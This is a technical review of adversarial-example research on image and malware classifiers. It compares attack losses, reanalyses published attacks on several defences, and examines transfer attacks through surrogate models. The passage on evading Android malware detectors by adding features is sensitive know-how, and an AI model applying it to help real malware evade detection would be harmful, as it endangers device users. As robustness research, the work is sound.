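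They explain the ranking by how a softmax probability changes between an image and its adversarial example. The probability of the target class is almost flat near the original image and then steepens exponentially. They put the average gradient at $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, near the original and at $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the search increases the probability of the target class and does almost nothing to keep the change small.

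This accounts well for the fourth loss in the table, which uses the target's probability itself. Carlini and Wagner found that it needed an average $c$ of about a million. They say that a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but this is doubtful. In a targeted attack the attacker lowers $-\log p_t$, whose slope with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$. When $p_t$ is tiny, this slope is close to $-1$, its steepest value. The result for the fifth loss also casts doubt on the argument. The printed formula for that loss is wrong, because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, but the loss is evidently a logarithm of the target's probability and so closely related to cross-entropy. It needed only 3 per cent more change than the best loss.

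Whether the gradient vanishes therefore depends on how the attacker uses cross-entropy as well as on the formula. On a very confident network, raising $-\log p_y$ for the true class stalls, but lowering $-\log p_t$ for a wrong class does not. Knowing that the developer trained with cross-entropy doesn't help the attacker choose between the two.

### A higher loss without an error

Usable gradients do not fix cross-entropy's other defect, which is that the image that maximizes it within the budget may be one that the network classifies correctly. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace this to the reason developers train with cross-entropy. It is a smooth upper bound on the error, so lowering it forces the error down. An attacker raises the bound instead, and the error can stay at zero while the bound rises.

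The first illustration shows that the mismatch between loss and accuracy grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a network that spreads its probability almost evenly but slightly favours the true class classifies an example correctly with a cross-entropy of about 6.9. A network that splits its probability between the true class and a single rival, with the rival just ahead, misclassifies it with a cross-entropy of about 0.7.

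They also give a complete example with a linear classifier whose three logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0, -1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.8.

| Attack | New input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise cross-entropy | $(0,\ -0.2)$ | $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 0.97 | correct |
| Maximise the margin for class 3 | $(0.57,\ -0.43)$ | $(0.43,\ -0.57,\ 0.57)$ | 0.92 | wrong |

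The attacker raises cross-entropy most by bringing the true class's logit down towards both rival logits at once, but the budget runs out before either rival overtakes it, so the prediction stays correct. Moving towards only one rival causes an error, even though the loss is lower.

Robey and colleagues prove that a margin attack can't fail in this way. For each wrong class $j$, the attacker maximises $z_j - z_y$ within the budget, then takes the largest of these maxima. If it is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example; otherwise, none exists within the budget. The proof covers any network but assumes that the attacker finds each maximum exactly, which gradient steps on a deep network don't guarantee.

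Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), follows the proof by running gradient ascent on the margin once for each wrong class and keeping the best result. They compared it with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, using four networks trained by earlier forms of adversarial training. Ten steps of BETA left robust accuracy 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than forty steps of PGD did. The comparison somewhat favours BETA, which ran ten steps for each of nine wrong classes and so used about ninety gradient computations to PGD's forty. But the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because increasing PGD from ten steps to forty lowered accuracy by less than one point on three of the networks and not at all on the fourth.

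### AutoAttack and the attack losses now in use

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, dealt with the choice of attack loss by using several. Their suite, AutoAttack, has four parts:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that needs no manual tuning, on cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, aimed at nine wrong classes;
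- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings stay the same for every dataset, network and norm. The user supplies the network, labelled images and a budget, but no information about how the developer trained the network.

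The DLR loss removes the problem of scale. Its untargeted form is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Like a margin loss, it is positive when the network is wrong. Suppose the logits are 12, 2 and $-3$, with the first class correct. The loss is $-10/15$, or about $-0.67$. Multiply the logits by 20 and it becomes $-200/300$, which is the same number. The division needs at least three classes.

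AutoAttack is still the standard reference in 2026. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025; the revised version cites work from 2026) compares new attacks with it. The paper also reports results for cross-entropy and DLR with the same optimiser, Auto-PGD, so the two losses can be compared directly. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for one network on each dataset. The budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. "Minimum margin" is a separate attack that optimises a margin.

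| Dataset | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Minimum margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 58.39 | 57.61 | 56.01 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 33.55 | 28.85 | 27.90 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 29.36 | 27.34 | 25.66 | 25.26 |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the attack lowered accuracy by 0.8, 4.7 and 2.0 points. With only one network per dataset, the exact sizes of these gaps mean little, but accuracy fell on all three datasets. An attacker who learned that the developer had trained with cross-entropy, and therefore attacked only with cross-entropy, would have done worse than one who ignored the training loss and used DLR.

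Once an attacker uses logit differences and tries several target classes, the exact formula makes almost no difference. Robey and colleagues ran BETA and targeted Auto-PGD for 30 steps each on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. The two attacks' results differed by at most 0.13 points. BETA's results were within 0.03 to 0.17 points of the full AutoAttack suite's, and it ran about five times faster.

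### Misalignment when the budget is shared

Margin losses have their own defect. Their average over many images can be lower for a classifier that makes more errors. Suppose one classifier gets 99 attacked images out of 100 wrong by a margin of 0.01 and the last one right by a margin of 100. Its average margin loss is about $-0.99$. A second classifier gets all 100 right by a margin of 0.1, for an average of $-0.1$.

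Le and colleagues prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error are those that amount to counting errors, up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each label. They also prove that, for cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, a classifier with a worst-case error rate arbitrarily close to 100 per cent can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier with no errors. This does not contradict Robey and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a single classifier and a single image. In that case, the sign of the margin determines whether the image is misclassified, and there is no averaging.

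The distinction matters to an attacker who has one budget for a whole set of images and must divide it among them. Le and colleagues also study this case, letting the attacker change some images by more than $\epsilon$ if others change less. They collected candidate images from each attack, then chose among them to cause as many errors as possible. This reversed the order of the two losses. With a limit on the mean squared change, candidates from Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered the average accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks to 40.4 per cent, against 43.4 per cent with DLR. Cross-entropy also did better on average on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The lowest figure for CIFAR-10, 29.5 per cent, came from a search they designed for this case, which follows the logit difference for a few leading rival classes and stops just past the decision boundary. The best attack loss thus depends on the form of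 the budget, which the attacker knows without any information about training.

Cross-entropy is also useful under the ordinary budget. In the three-network comparison, the cross-entropy attack alone reduced accuracy by 84 to 90 per cent as much as AutoAttack did, and took 5 to 7 minutes per dataset instead of 45 to 104. One untargeted run takes account of every rival class, whereas a targeted attack needs a separate run for each class it tries, so an attacker limited to a few gradient computations per image may make faster progress with cross-entropy than with a full set of targeted runs. Cross-entropy is not faster than every margin attack, since the minimum-margin attack took 2 to 5 minutes and broke more images. It is a sensible first attempt when the attacker has the parameters, and the attacker can use it without knowing which loss the developer minimised.

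## When does ignoring the training loss make an attack fail?

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained with cross-entropy, on either ordinary or adversarial images, so an attacker who assumed that loss would have been right. Some defences deliberately use a different training loss. An attacker who still maximises cross-entropy against such a network may fail badly, and a plausible explanation is that the attacker didn't know, or didn't use, the new loss.

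The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on thirteen defences are a good test of that explanation. The defences came from leading machine-learning conferences, and the defenders had already tested almost all of them with attacks adapted to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They had the parameters, papers and source code, so they always knew the training loss, but their successful attacks did not always use it. The three defences below all changed how the developer trained the network, and the original attacks on them failed for quite different reasons.

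### A loss built around fixed centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replace cross-entropy with what they call the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. Before training starts, the developer picks one point per class, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, in the space of the network's features (the numbers that its last hidden layer produces). All these centres lie at the same distance from the origin and as far from one another as possible, so three of them form an equilateral triangle. Training then pulls the features $g(x)$ of each image towards the centre of its class:

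$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x) - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

To classify a new image, the network picks the nearest centre:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

Pang and colleagues argue that their loss makes a classifier more robust because it packs the features of each class densely together, while cross-entropy lets them spread thinly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255, it classified 24.8 per cent correctly, compared with 3.6 per cent for a network trained with cross-entropy.

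An attacker who wants to use cross-entropy here needs logits, and the natural choice is minus the squared distance to each centre. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the logits and found them very odd: the largest was usually near 0 and the rest were near $-200$. The geometry accounts for this. Pang and colleagues put the ten centres at distance 10 from the origin, which makes any two of them about 14.9 apart, and 14.9 squared is about 222. An image whose features sit exactly on the right centre therefore has a logit of 0 for the true class and $-222$ for every other class. (Tramèr and colleagues write the logits as plain distances, but then the rest would be near $-15$.)

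With gaps that large, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, for the numerical reasons given in the previous section. The remedy described there, dividing the logits by a constant, helped only a little. It lowered accuracy from 24 to 18 per cent, so vanishing gradients were not the whole problem. Tramèr and colleagues then gave up on cross-entropy and minimised

$$\|g(x') - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

for each target class $i$ in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5 per cent at a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 after rounding.

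### Did the training loss supply the answer?

Apart from the factor of a half, this attack loss is the training loss with a wrong class in place of the true one. But the attackers' knowledge of how the network was trained isn't enough to explain why the attack worked, because Pang and colleagues, who trained the network, report attacking it with the training loss themselves.

| Attack on the Max-Mahalanobis network | Run by | Accuracy left |
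|---|---|---|
| Maximise the training loss for the true class, 50 steps | Pang and colleagues | 24.8% |
| Minimise the training loss for a target class, 50 steps | Pang and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Maximise cross-entropy | Tramèr and colleagues | 24% |
| The same, with rescaled logits | Tramèr and colleagues | 18% |
| Minimise the squared distance to each target centre in turn | Tramèr and colleagues | under 0.5% |

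The attack in the top row can move an image's features far from the true class's centre without causing an error, because the classifier is wrong only when another centre is closer. Take three classes with centres at $(10, 0)$, $(-5, 8.66)$ and $(-5, -8.66)$, and an image of the first class whose features are at $(10.1, 0)$. The training loss is the squared loss from the earlier worked example, with features in place of a score. Its gradient with respect to the features is $(0.1, 0)$, which points away from all three centres. If the attacker follows it to $(20, 0)$, the loss reaches 50, but the first centre is still by far the nearest, so the classifier is still right. At $(2, 5)$ the loss is only 44.5, but the second centre is closer than the first (7.9 against 9.4), so the classifier is wrong.

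Pang and colleagues partly recognised this. They write in an appendix that the best attack loss for causing a wrong answer is the difference between the distance to the true centre and the distance to the nearest wrong centre. They used that difference in their Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, but used only the training loss in PGD.

They also offered evidence that their gradients were sound. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network at many nearby points, so it can work when backpropagation doesn't. As they raised the number of points per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy under ten steps of untargeted SPSA fell from 57 to 37 per cent, close to the 36 per cent under ten steps of PGD. They took this agreement as a sign that gradient masking was not protecting the network. But both attacks maximised the same attack loss, so the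 agreement is decent evidence that PGD was maximising the loss effectively, but does not indicate whether a higher loss meant a wrong answer.

The result in the second row is harder to explain, because that attack minimises the same function as the one in the last row. One difference is that Tramèr and colleagues aimed at every class, whereas Pang and colleagues' formula has a single target label. If the attempt at each of the nine targets failed on 29 per cent of the images, and the failures were independent, all nine would fail on about one image in 70,000. The failures are certainly not independent, because some images are hard to push towards any class, but with the extra targets a fall from 26.6 per cent to under 0.5 per cent is not surprising. Tramèr and colleagues may also have searched longer, but they do not give the number of steps for this attack.

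Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation maximised cross-entropy and contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, which contradicts Pang and colleagues' paper. Since 24 and 24.8 per cent are so close, the two papers may be describing the same attack, one of them wrongly. If Pang and colleagues are right, attackers who used the training loss still failed on about a quarter of the images, and Tramèr and colleagues did better because they searched better. If Tramèr and colleagues are right, the top two rows of the table show only how cross-entropy performed, and nobody had tried the training loss before they did.

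### What the decision rule already gives away

The attacker could have found the successful attack without the training loss. Someone with full access to the network has the function $g$, the ten centres and the code that picks the nearest one. To make the network output "cat", the attacker has to bring the features closer to the cat centre than to any other. Tramèr and colleagues remark that the training procedure and its justification are complicated but the decision rule is simple, and they derive their attack from the decision rule.

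If the logits are minus the squared distances to the class centres, minimising the squared distance to a wrong class's centre is the same as maximising that class's logit. An attacker could therefore produce the same attack without knowing about the Max-Mahalanobis loss, by choosing a wrong class and maximising its logit.

An ordinary margin attack should work nearly as well. Tramèr and colleagues leave this as an exercise for the reader, but most of the answer follows from the algebra. Because all the centres are equally far from the origin, the squared terms cancel and the margin of class $j$ over the true class is

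$$z_j - z_y = \|g-\mu_y\|_2^2 - \|g-\mu_j\|_2^2 = 2\, g \cdot (\mu_j - \mu_y)$$

Its gradient with respect to the features is $2(\mu_j - \mu_y)$. The attack that worked follows $2(\mu_j - g)$. The two directions are the same when the features sit on the true centre, where $g = \mu_y$, and they stay parallel while the features move in a straight line from one centre to the other. A deep network will not move its features perfectly straight, so the two attacks will differ somewhat. Still, it would be odd if one reduced accuracy to 0.5 per cent and the other only to 20 per cent.

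The defenders' figures support this. Their Carlini–Wagner attack used exactly half the margin above, and it needed an average $\ell_2$ change of only 0.17 to cause an error. It needed 0.63 or 0.68 against networks they had adversarially trained with cross-entropy, and 0.07 against an undefended one. A change of size 0.17 fits within the 8/255 budget if it is spread evenly over 30 or more of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. An average $\ell_2$ distance can't be converted into a success rate under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, but a network this easy to fool with a margin loss was unlikely to keep a quarter of its accuracy under a good attack.

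Later tests of generic attacks support the same conclusion. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested AutoAttack, which uses no information about training, on more than 50 models and reported lower accuracy than the defenders had claimed for all but one. Those models use many kinds of defence. Defensive distillation is more closely related to the Max-Mahalanobis network. It trains a network on the probabilities that another network outputs and, as Tramèr and colleagues note, produces similarly extreme logits. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), AutoAttack reduced a distilled network's accuracy to 2.85 per cent at a budget of 4/255.

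The training loss therefore has no added value here, as the opening section defines it, for an attacker who has the parameters and enough time, though knowing it may have saved time. Tramèr and colleagues say that whenever a defence changes the training loss, their first hypothesis is that cross-entropy will be a poor attack loss for the new network, and they advise anyone attacking such a defence to study the attack loss carefully. This is good advice about choosing which function to maximise, but it is easy to misread as advice to maximise the training loss. The example with three centres shows how badly that can fail. An attacker who knew nothing about the training would have had much the same warning from looking at the logits.

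### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's defence changes both what each network learns and how the ensemble makes a prediction. The developer gives every class a codeword, a string of $M$ zeros and ones, and trains $M$ networks, each to output one bit of the codeword. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to the $M$ outputs. Suppose the codeword is 1100 for "cat" and 1010 for "dog". If the outputs for an image are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared distance is 0.15 to "cat" and 1.15 to "dog", so the ensemble predicts "cat". An attacker who wants "dog" has to lower the second output and raise the third. Since the networks have learned different tasks, a change that fools one of them may not fool another.

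Verma and Swami reported 57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 0.031, and nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then be right more than about 10 per cent of the time. An attack that leaves accuracy at nearly 40 per cent must therefore have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Verma and Swami took these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy dropped steeply as the budget grew.

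Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code that computes the ensemble's prediction. That code passed each network's raw output through a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), took the logarithm, and applied a softmax. The cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm. Each step can lose information to rounding. The sigmoid of a large number rounds to exactly 1, as the softmax probability did in the previous section, so the attacker gets no gradient from a confident network.

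The attackers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20 per cent. Routine measures then brought it under 5 per cent. The attackers targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each of those attacks five times from different random starts, and counted a success if any of the 100 steps in a run produced a wrong answer, even if the last one didn't.

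The original attack failed here because of its attack loss, as it did against the Max-Mahalanobis network, but the training loss matters even less to the repair. The margin loss is standard. An attacker could have learned everything else needed from the prediction code alone, including that it takes the logarithm of a sigmoid. Knowing only that each network had learned to predict a bit would not have revealed that step.

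### A new objective and an ordinary attack

The third defence changes the training objective most visibly, and there the change turned out not to matter at all. It comes from most of the same researchers as the Max-Mahalanobis loss. They train several networks together and reward them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that an attacker will struggle to fool them all at once. The objective for one image is

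$$\sum_m L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(f(x)) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2$$

where $f_m(x)$ is the vector of probabilities from network $m$ and $f(x)$ is the ensemble's combined prediction. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is large when the combined prediction spreads its probability over many classes. To compute the volume term, the developer drops the leading class from each network's probabilities, scales what is left to length one, and measures the volume that the resulting vectors span. If the networks all rank the wrong classes alike, the volume is close to zero.

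Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this objective that would encourage gradient masking, so they expected standard attacks to work. They had reasons to distrust the published results. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed more robust than one of the best adversarially trained networks (30.4 against 27.8 per cent), which was implausible. PGD also tended to do worse than an older attack that differs only in starting at the original image instead of a random point.

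The explanation was dull. The defenders had run ten steps, each a tenth of the budget in length. Ten such steps add up to exactly one budget, so an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the allowed range in a given pixel only if the gradient for that pixel keeps the same sign all ten times. Tramèr and colleagues took the defenders' evaluation code and trained networks, set the budget at 0.01, and improved the search bit by bit:

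| Attack on the diversity-trained ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Ten short steps, as reported by the defenders | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The boundary attack, by Bethge and the paper's co-author Brendel, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, well outside the budget, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. None of these steps uses the entropy or the volume term. An attacker who added those terms to the attack loss would probably have done worse, since the ensemble's diversity can change without its answer changing.

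Knowing the objective helped the attackers a little here. They could infer from it that they probably didn't need a special attack loss, and so that the weak results were probably due to a weak search. But they could have tried longer steps first without reading the objective, and that change alone accounts for 22 of the 48 points.

### Can search replace the knowledge?

These cases are limited as evidence because the attackers had read the defenders' papers, and no second team attacked the same networks without having read them. Yao and colleagues come closer to that experiment by having a program choose the attack. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, has full access to the network as it runs but not to the training data or the training algorithm. They chose this restriction because an attacker often cannot recover that information from the network alone.

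The program searches over combinations of attack algorithms, network modifications and attack losses. It can vary the algorithm's settings, such as the number of steps and restarts. It can alter a copy of the network to make it easier to attack, for example by deleting any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions, and then test the results on the real network. The attack loss can be cross-entropy, a margin loss, the DLR loss, a single class's score, or the distance between the logits of the attacked image and those of a natural image from the target class. Most of these losses can use either logits or probabilities, and can push towards a wrong class, away from the true one, or both.

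The search first picks the best alteration of the network. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the most successful quarter of the attacks, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack remains. It then looks for another attack that works on the images where the first one failed, and usually stops after three attacks.

Yao and colleagues did not run the tool on any of the three defences above, but its search space includes nearly all the components of the hand-made attacks. The tool can raise a target class's logit, which is the attack that broke the Max-Mahalanobis network. It can also delete a sigmoid and a logarithm, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand, because both keep the dimensions of their input. Its settings include longer steps, more steps and restarts. Only the boundary attack is missing, and it accounted for the last seven points against the diversity-trained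 ensemble. The overlap exists because Yao and colleagues built the search space by studying successful hand-made attacks. Their tool therefore uses no information about a particular target's training, but it depends heavily on what people had learned from attacking other targets.

On 23 defended networks, the tool lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack in ten cases and did about equally well in the other thirteen. The largest gain was against a form of adversarial training by Stutz and colleagues, which includes a detector that rejects some inputs instead of classifying them. AutoAttack left robust accuracy at 77.64 per cent, counting only inputs that the detector accepts, while the best attack that the defenders had designed for their own method left it at 31.6 per cent. The tool reduced it to 46.36 per cent with three attacks and 26.87 per cent with eight. One of the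 losses it found was a margin between probabilities, which serves much the same purpose as the loss in the defenders' own attack. In this case, the search found by trial and error what the defenders knew from designing the method, but it needed the longer sequence of attacks to beat their result.

Searching over an attack's other settings helped more than searching over its loss. When Yao and colleagues limited the tool to each attack's default loss, its score fell by about 3 per cent on average over nine networks. Tuning the settings of four standard attacks, with their losses fixed, made the best of them about 5.5 per cent stronger. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different experiments, but they are consistent with what happened with the diversity-trained ensemble.

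*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) widens the search by letting a program build new loss formulas from basic operations such as exponentials, maxima and softmax. It simplifies five of the resulting formulas and compares them with hand-made losses on seven adversarially trained networks not used in the search. Only three of 210 accuracy measurements were worse than with the hand-made losses, and the best new formula beat the best old one by 0.8 to 2.4 per cent. The formulas also kept their advantage with more steps and larger budgets than those used in the search. An attacker can therefore reuse a good attack loss on a network not used in the search, without knowing how the developer trained it, though the gain over existing losses is small and the test covered only adversarially trained networks.

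Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs its own careful analysis. Yao and colleagues partly agree. They describe their search space as incomplete and leave the invention of new kinds of attack to people. Against one detector-based defence, a hand-made attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 per cent, while Yao and colleagues' tool reduced it to 3.07 per cent. The tool's search takes from 40 minutes to about 26 hours per network on a single graphics card. A helpful hint about the defence might save an attacker who has the parameters about that much time.

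## Does a surrogate trained with the same loss transfer better?

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters cannot compute its gradients. The usual way round this is a transfer attack, which has five steps:

1. Collect labelled data that resemble the target's training data. An attacker who can query the target may use its answers as the labels.
2. Choose an architecture and a training loss for the surrogate.
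3. Train the surrogate.
4. Choose an attack loss and maximise it on the surrogate within the budget, for example with PGD.
5. Submit the altered input to the target.

The attacker therefore chooses a loss twice, once to train the surrogate in step 2 and once to attack it in step 4. Knowing the target's training loss mainly affects the first choice. In step 4 the attacker has full access to the surrogate and can use any attack loss, regardless of which loss the surrogate was trained with. Copying the target's training loss helps only if the surrogate's gradients then produce attacks that work better against the target.

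### Three quantities behind transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out what "work better" means. Let $\nabla_x \ell$ be the gradient of the attack loss on the target and $\nabla_x \hat\ell$ the same gradient on the surrogate. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

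$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2} = \epsilon\, S\, R$$

where

$$S = \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2\, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient, and $R$, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. If the target's gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the surrogate's is $(1, 0)$, then $S$ is 5 and $R$ is 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the transfer attack raises the target's loss by 0.3, while an attacker with the target's parameters could raise it by 0.5.

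Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

The average is taken over training sets $D$ that the attacker might have drawn from the same source. If $V$ is large, the peak the attacker climbs may exist only because of the particular training set drawn, and the target may have no peak there.

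$S$ depends only on the target, so the attacker can't change it. A better surrogate therefore needs a higher $R$ or a lower $V$. Training it with the target's loss might raise $R$, but the attacker can't check this directly because computing $R$ requires the target's gradient.

There is also a reason to expect some alignment between classifiers trained with different losses. Take two training inputs, $a$ from one class and $b$ from the other, and any linear classifier that gets both right. Its score $w \cdot x + c$ is positive at $a$ and negative at $b$, so subtracting one from the other gives

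$$w \cdot (b - a) < 0$$

Moving from $a$ towards $b$ therefore lowers the score of every such classifier, whatever loss its developer minimised. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) proves that shared adversarial directions exist for linear classifiers and for two-layer networks.

The simple argument gives the attacker a direction but doesn't guarantee that a small change will be enough. The attacker might have to go nearly all the way to $b$, which would turn a picture of an 8 into a picture of a 9. The argument also doesn't apply to deep networks, or to a classifier that gets $a$ or $b$ wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how much a matching loss helps within a realistic perturbation budget.

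### Handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits for the target and a different 5,900 for the surrogate. Three of their learners produce linear classifiers and differ mainly in training loss. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and ridge regression uses the squared loss. Each objective also penalises large weights, and the researchers tested a weak and a strong penalty.

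The experiment varies the surrogate's training loss but keeps the attack loss fixed at $-y$ times the classifier's score, where $y$ is the true label. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the gradient of this attack loss with respect to the input is $-y\,w$, so $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

The table gives the percentage error rate of the strongly regularised targets on the altered inputs. Inputs that the target got wrong before they were altered count as errors. The digit results use an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The malware results come from a second experiment with the same learners.

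| Surrogate (strength of penalty) | Digits: SVM | Digits: logistic | Digits: ridge | Malware: SVM | Malware: logistic | Malware: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (weak) | 11 | 23 | 19 | 25 | 77 | 31 |
| SVM (strong) | 70 | 81 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 25 |
| Logistic (weak) | 18 | 37 | 37 | 31 | 89 | 47 |
| Logistic (strong) | 41 | 64 | 70 | 74 | 98 | 47 |
| Ridge (weak) | 8 | 15 | 27 | 10 | 18 | 52 |
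| Ridge (strong) | 23 | 47 | 81 | 19 | 60 | 99 |

On the digits, a matching loss helps a little. Over all 36 pairs of linear surrogate and target, including the weakly regularised targets, the average error is 53 per cent when the losses match and 44 per cent when they don't. The surrogate's regularisation matters far more, as the average error is 67 per cent with strongly regularised surrogates and 27 per cent with weakly regularised ones.

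An attacker who always used the strongly regularised SVM as the surrogate would have gained at most one point from learning the target's loss. That SVM was the best surrogate against five of the six linear targets, including both logistic ones, and was one point behind the best against the sixth.

Gradient alignment explains much of this. Two weakly regularised SVMs, trained on different digits with the same loss and settings, had an average alignment of only 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. For two strongly regularised SVMs, it was 0.88. With a weak penalty, each classifier fits the quirks of its own training sample, and using the same loss does not make those quirks more similar.

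These figures do not show that the hinge loss makes better surrogates than the logistic loss. Demontis and colleagues warn that regularisation strengths can be compared only within one learning algorithm, so their "strong" setting for the SVM may have been stronger than the one for logistic regression.

### Android malware

The second experiment gave a very different answer. Its classifiers separate malicious Android apps from legitimate ones by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker may add up to 30 features but remove none, so as not to break the malware. The error rate is the share of 1,000 malicious apps that the target classifies as legitimate.

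Over the same 36 pairs, the average error is 86 per cent when the losses match and 55 per cent when they don't. This 31-point gap is about twice the gap between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates, which average 73 and 58 per cent.

Much of the advantage of matching the loss comes from ridge targets. A strongly regularised ridge surrogate fooled the strongly regularised ridge target on 99 per cent of the apps, while no SVM, logistic or neural-network surrogate fooled it on more than 47 per cent. An attacker who knew only that the target was a linear classifier would have gained 52 percentage points by learning that its developer had used the squared loss. When surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data, ridge surrogates still caused the two ridge targets to make errors on 51 to 71 per cent of the apps, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for the other linear surrogates.

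The alignments again fit the results. On the digits, the strongly regularised SVM and another ridge classifier were about equally well aligned with the corresponding ridge target (0.50 and 0.47). On the malware data, the SVM's alignment was much lower than the ridge classifier's (0.12 against 0.61).

Demontis and colleagues do not discuss why the squared loss differs here, but the form of the budget may be part of the reason. Suppose a surrogate gives two features weights of 5 and 1, while the target gives them 1 and 5. An $\ell_2$ attack changes both features and achieves 38 per cent of the largest possible effect on the target. An attacker who can change only one feature picks the wrong one and achieves 20 per cent. An attack limited to a few features therefore transfers well only if the surrogate ranks the features in roughly the same order as the target.

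An attacker who doesn't know the loss could hedge by dividing the 30 changes among several surrogates. Ten changes chosen on a strongly regularised ridge surrogate already fooled the weakly regularised ridge target on 80 per cent of the apps, and ten chosen on a strongly regularised logistic surrogate fooled the weakly regularised SVM on 83 per cent. Combining the two sets, which nobody tried in this experiment, might recover much of the success lost by not knowing the loss, though changes chosen for one target could also undo some of the effect on another.

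### Label smoothing in deep networks

Changing the learner in these experiments also changes the optimiser and the meaning of the penalty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, report a cleaner comparison for deep networks. They trained surrogates with the same architecture on the same images, some with ordinary cross-entropy and some with label smoothing. Label smoothing asks the network to give the true class a probability slightly below 1 and to share the rest equally among the other classes. With $K$ classes and a smoothing level $s$, it minimises

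$$\ell_{\mathrm{LS}} = -(1-s)\log p_y - \frac{s}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

Zhang and colleagues classify this as altering the data because it replaces the labels. It is equally a change of training loss, since the new labels depend only on the true class.

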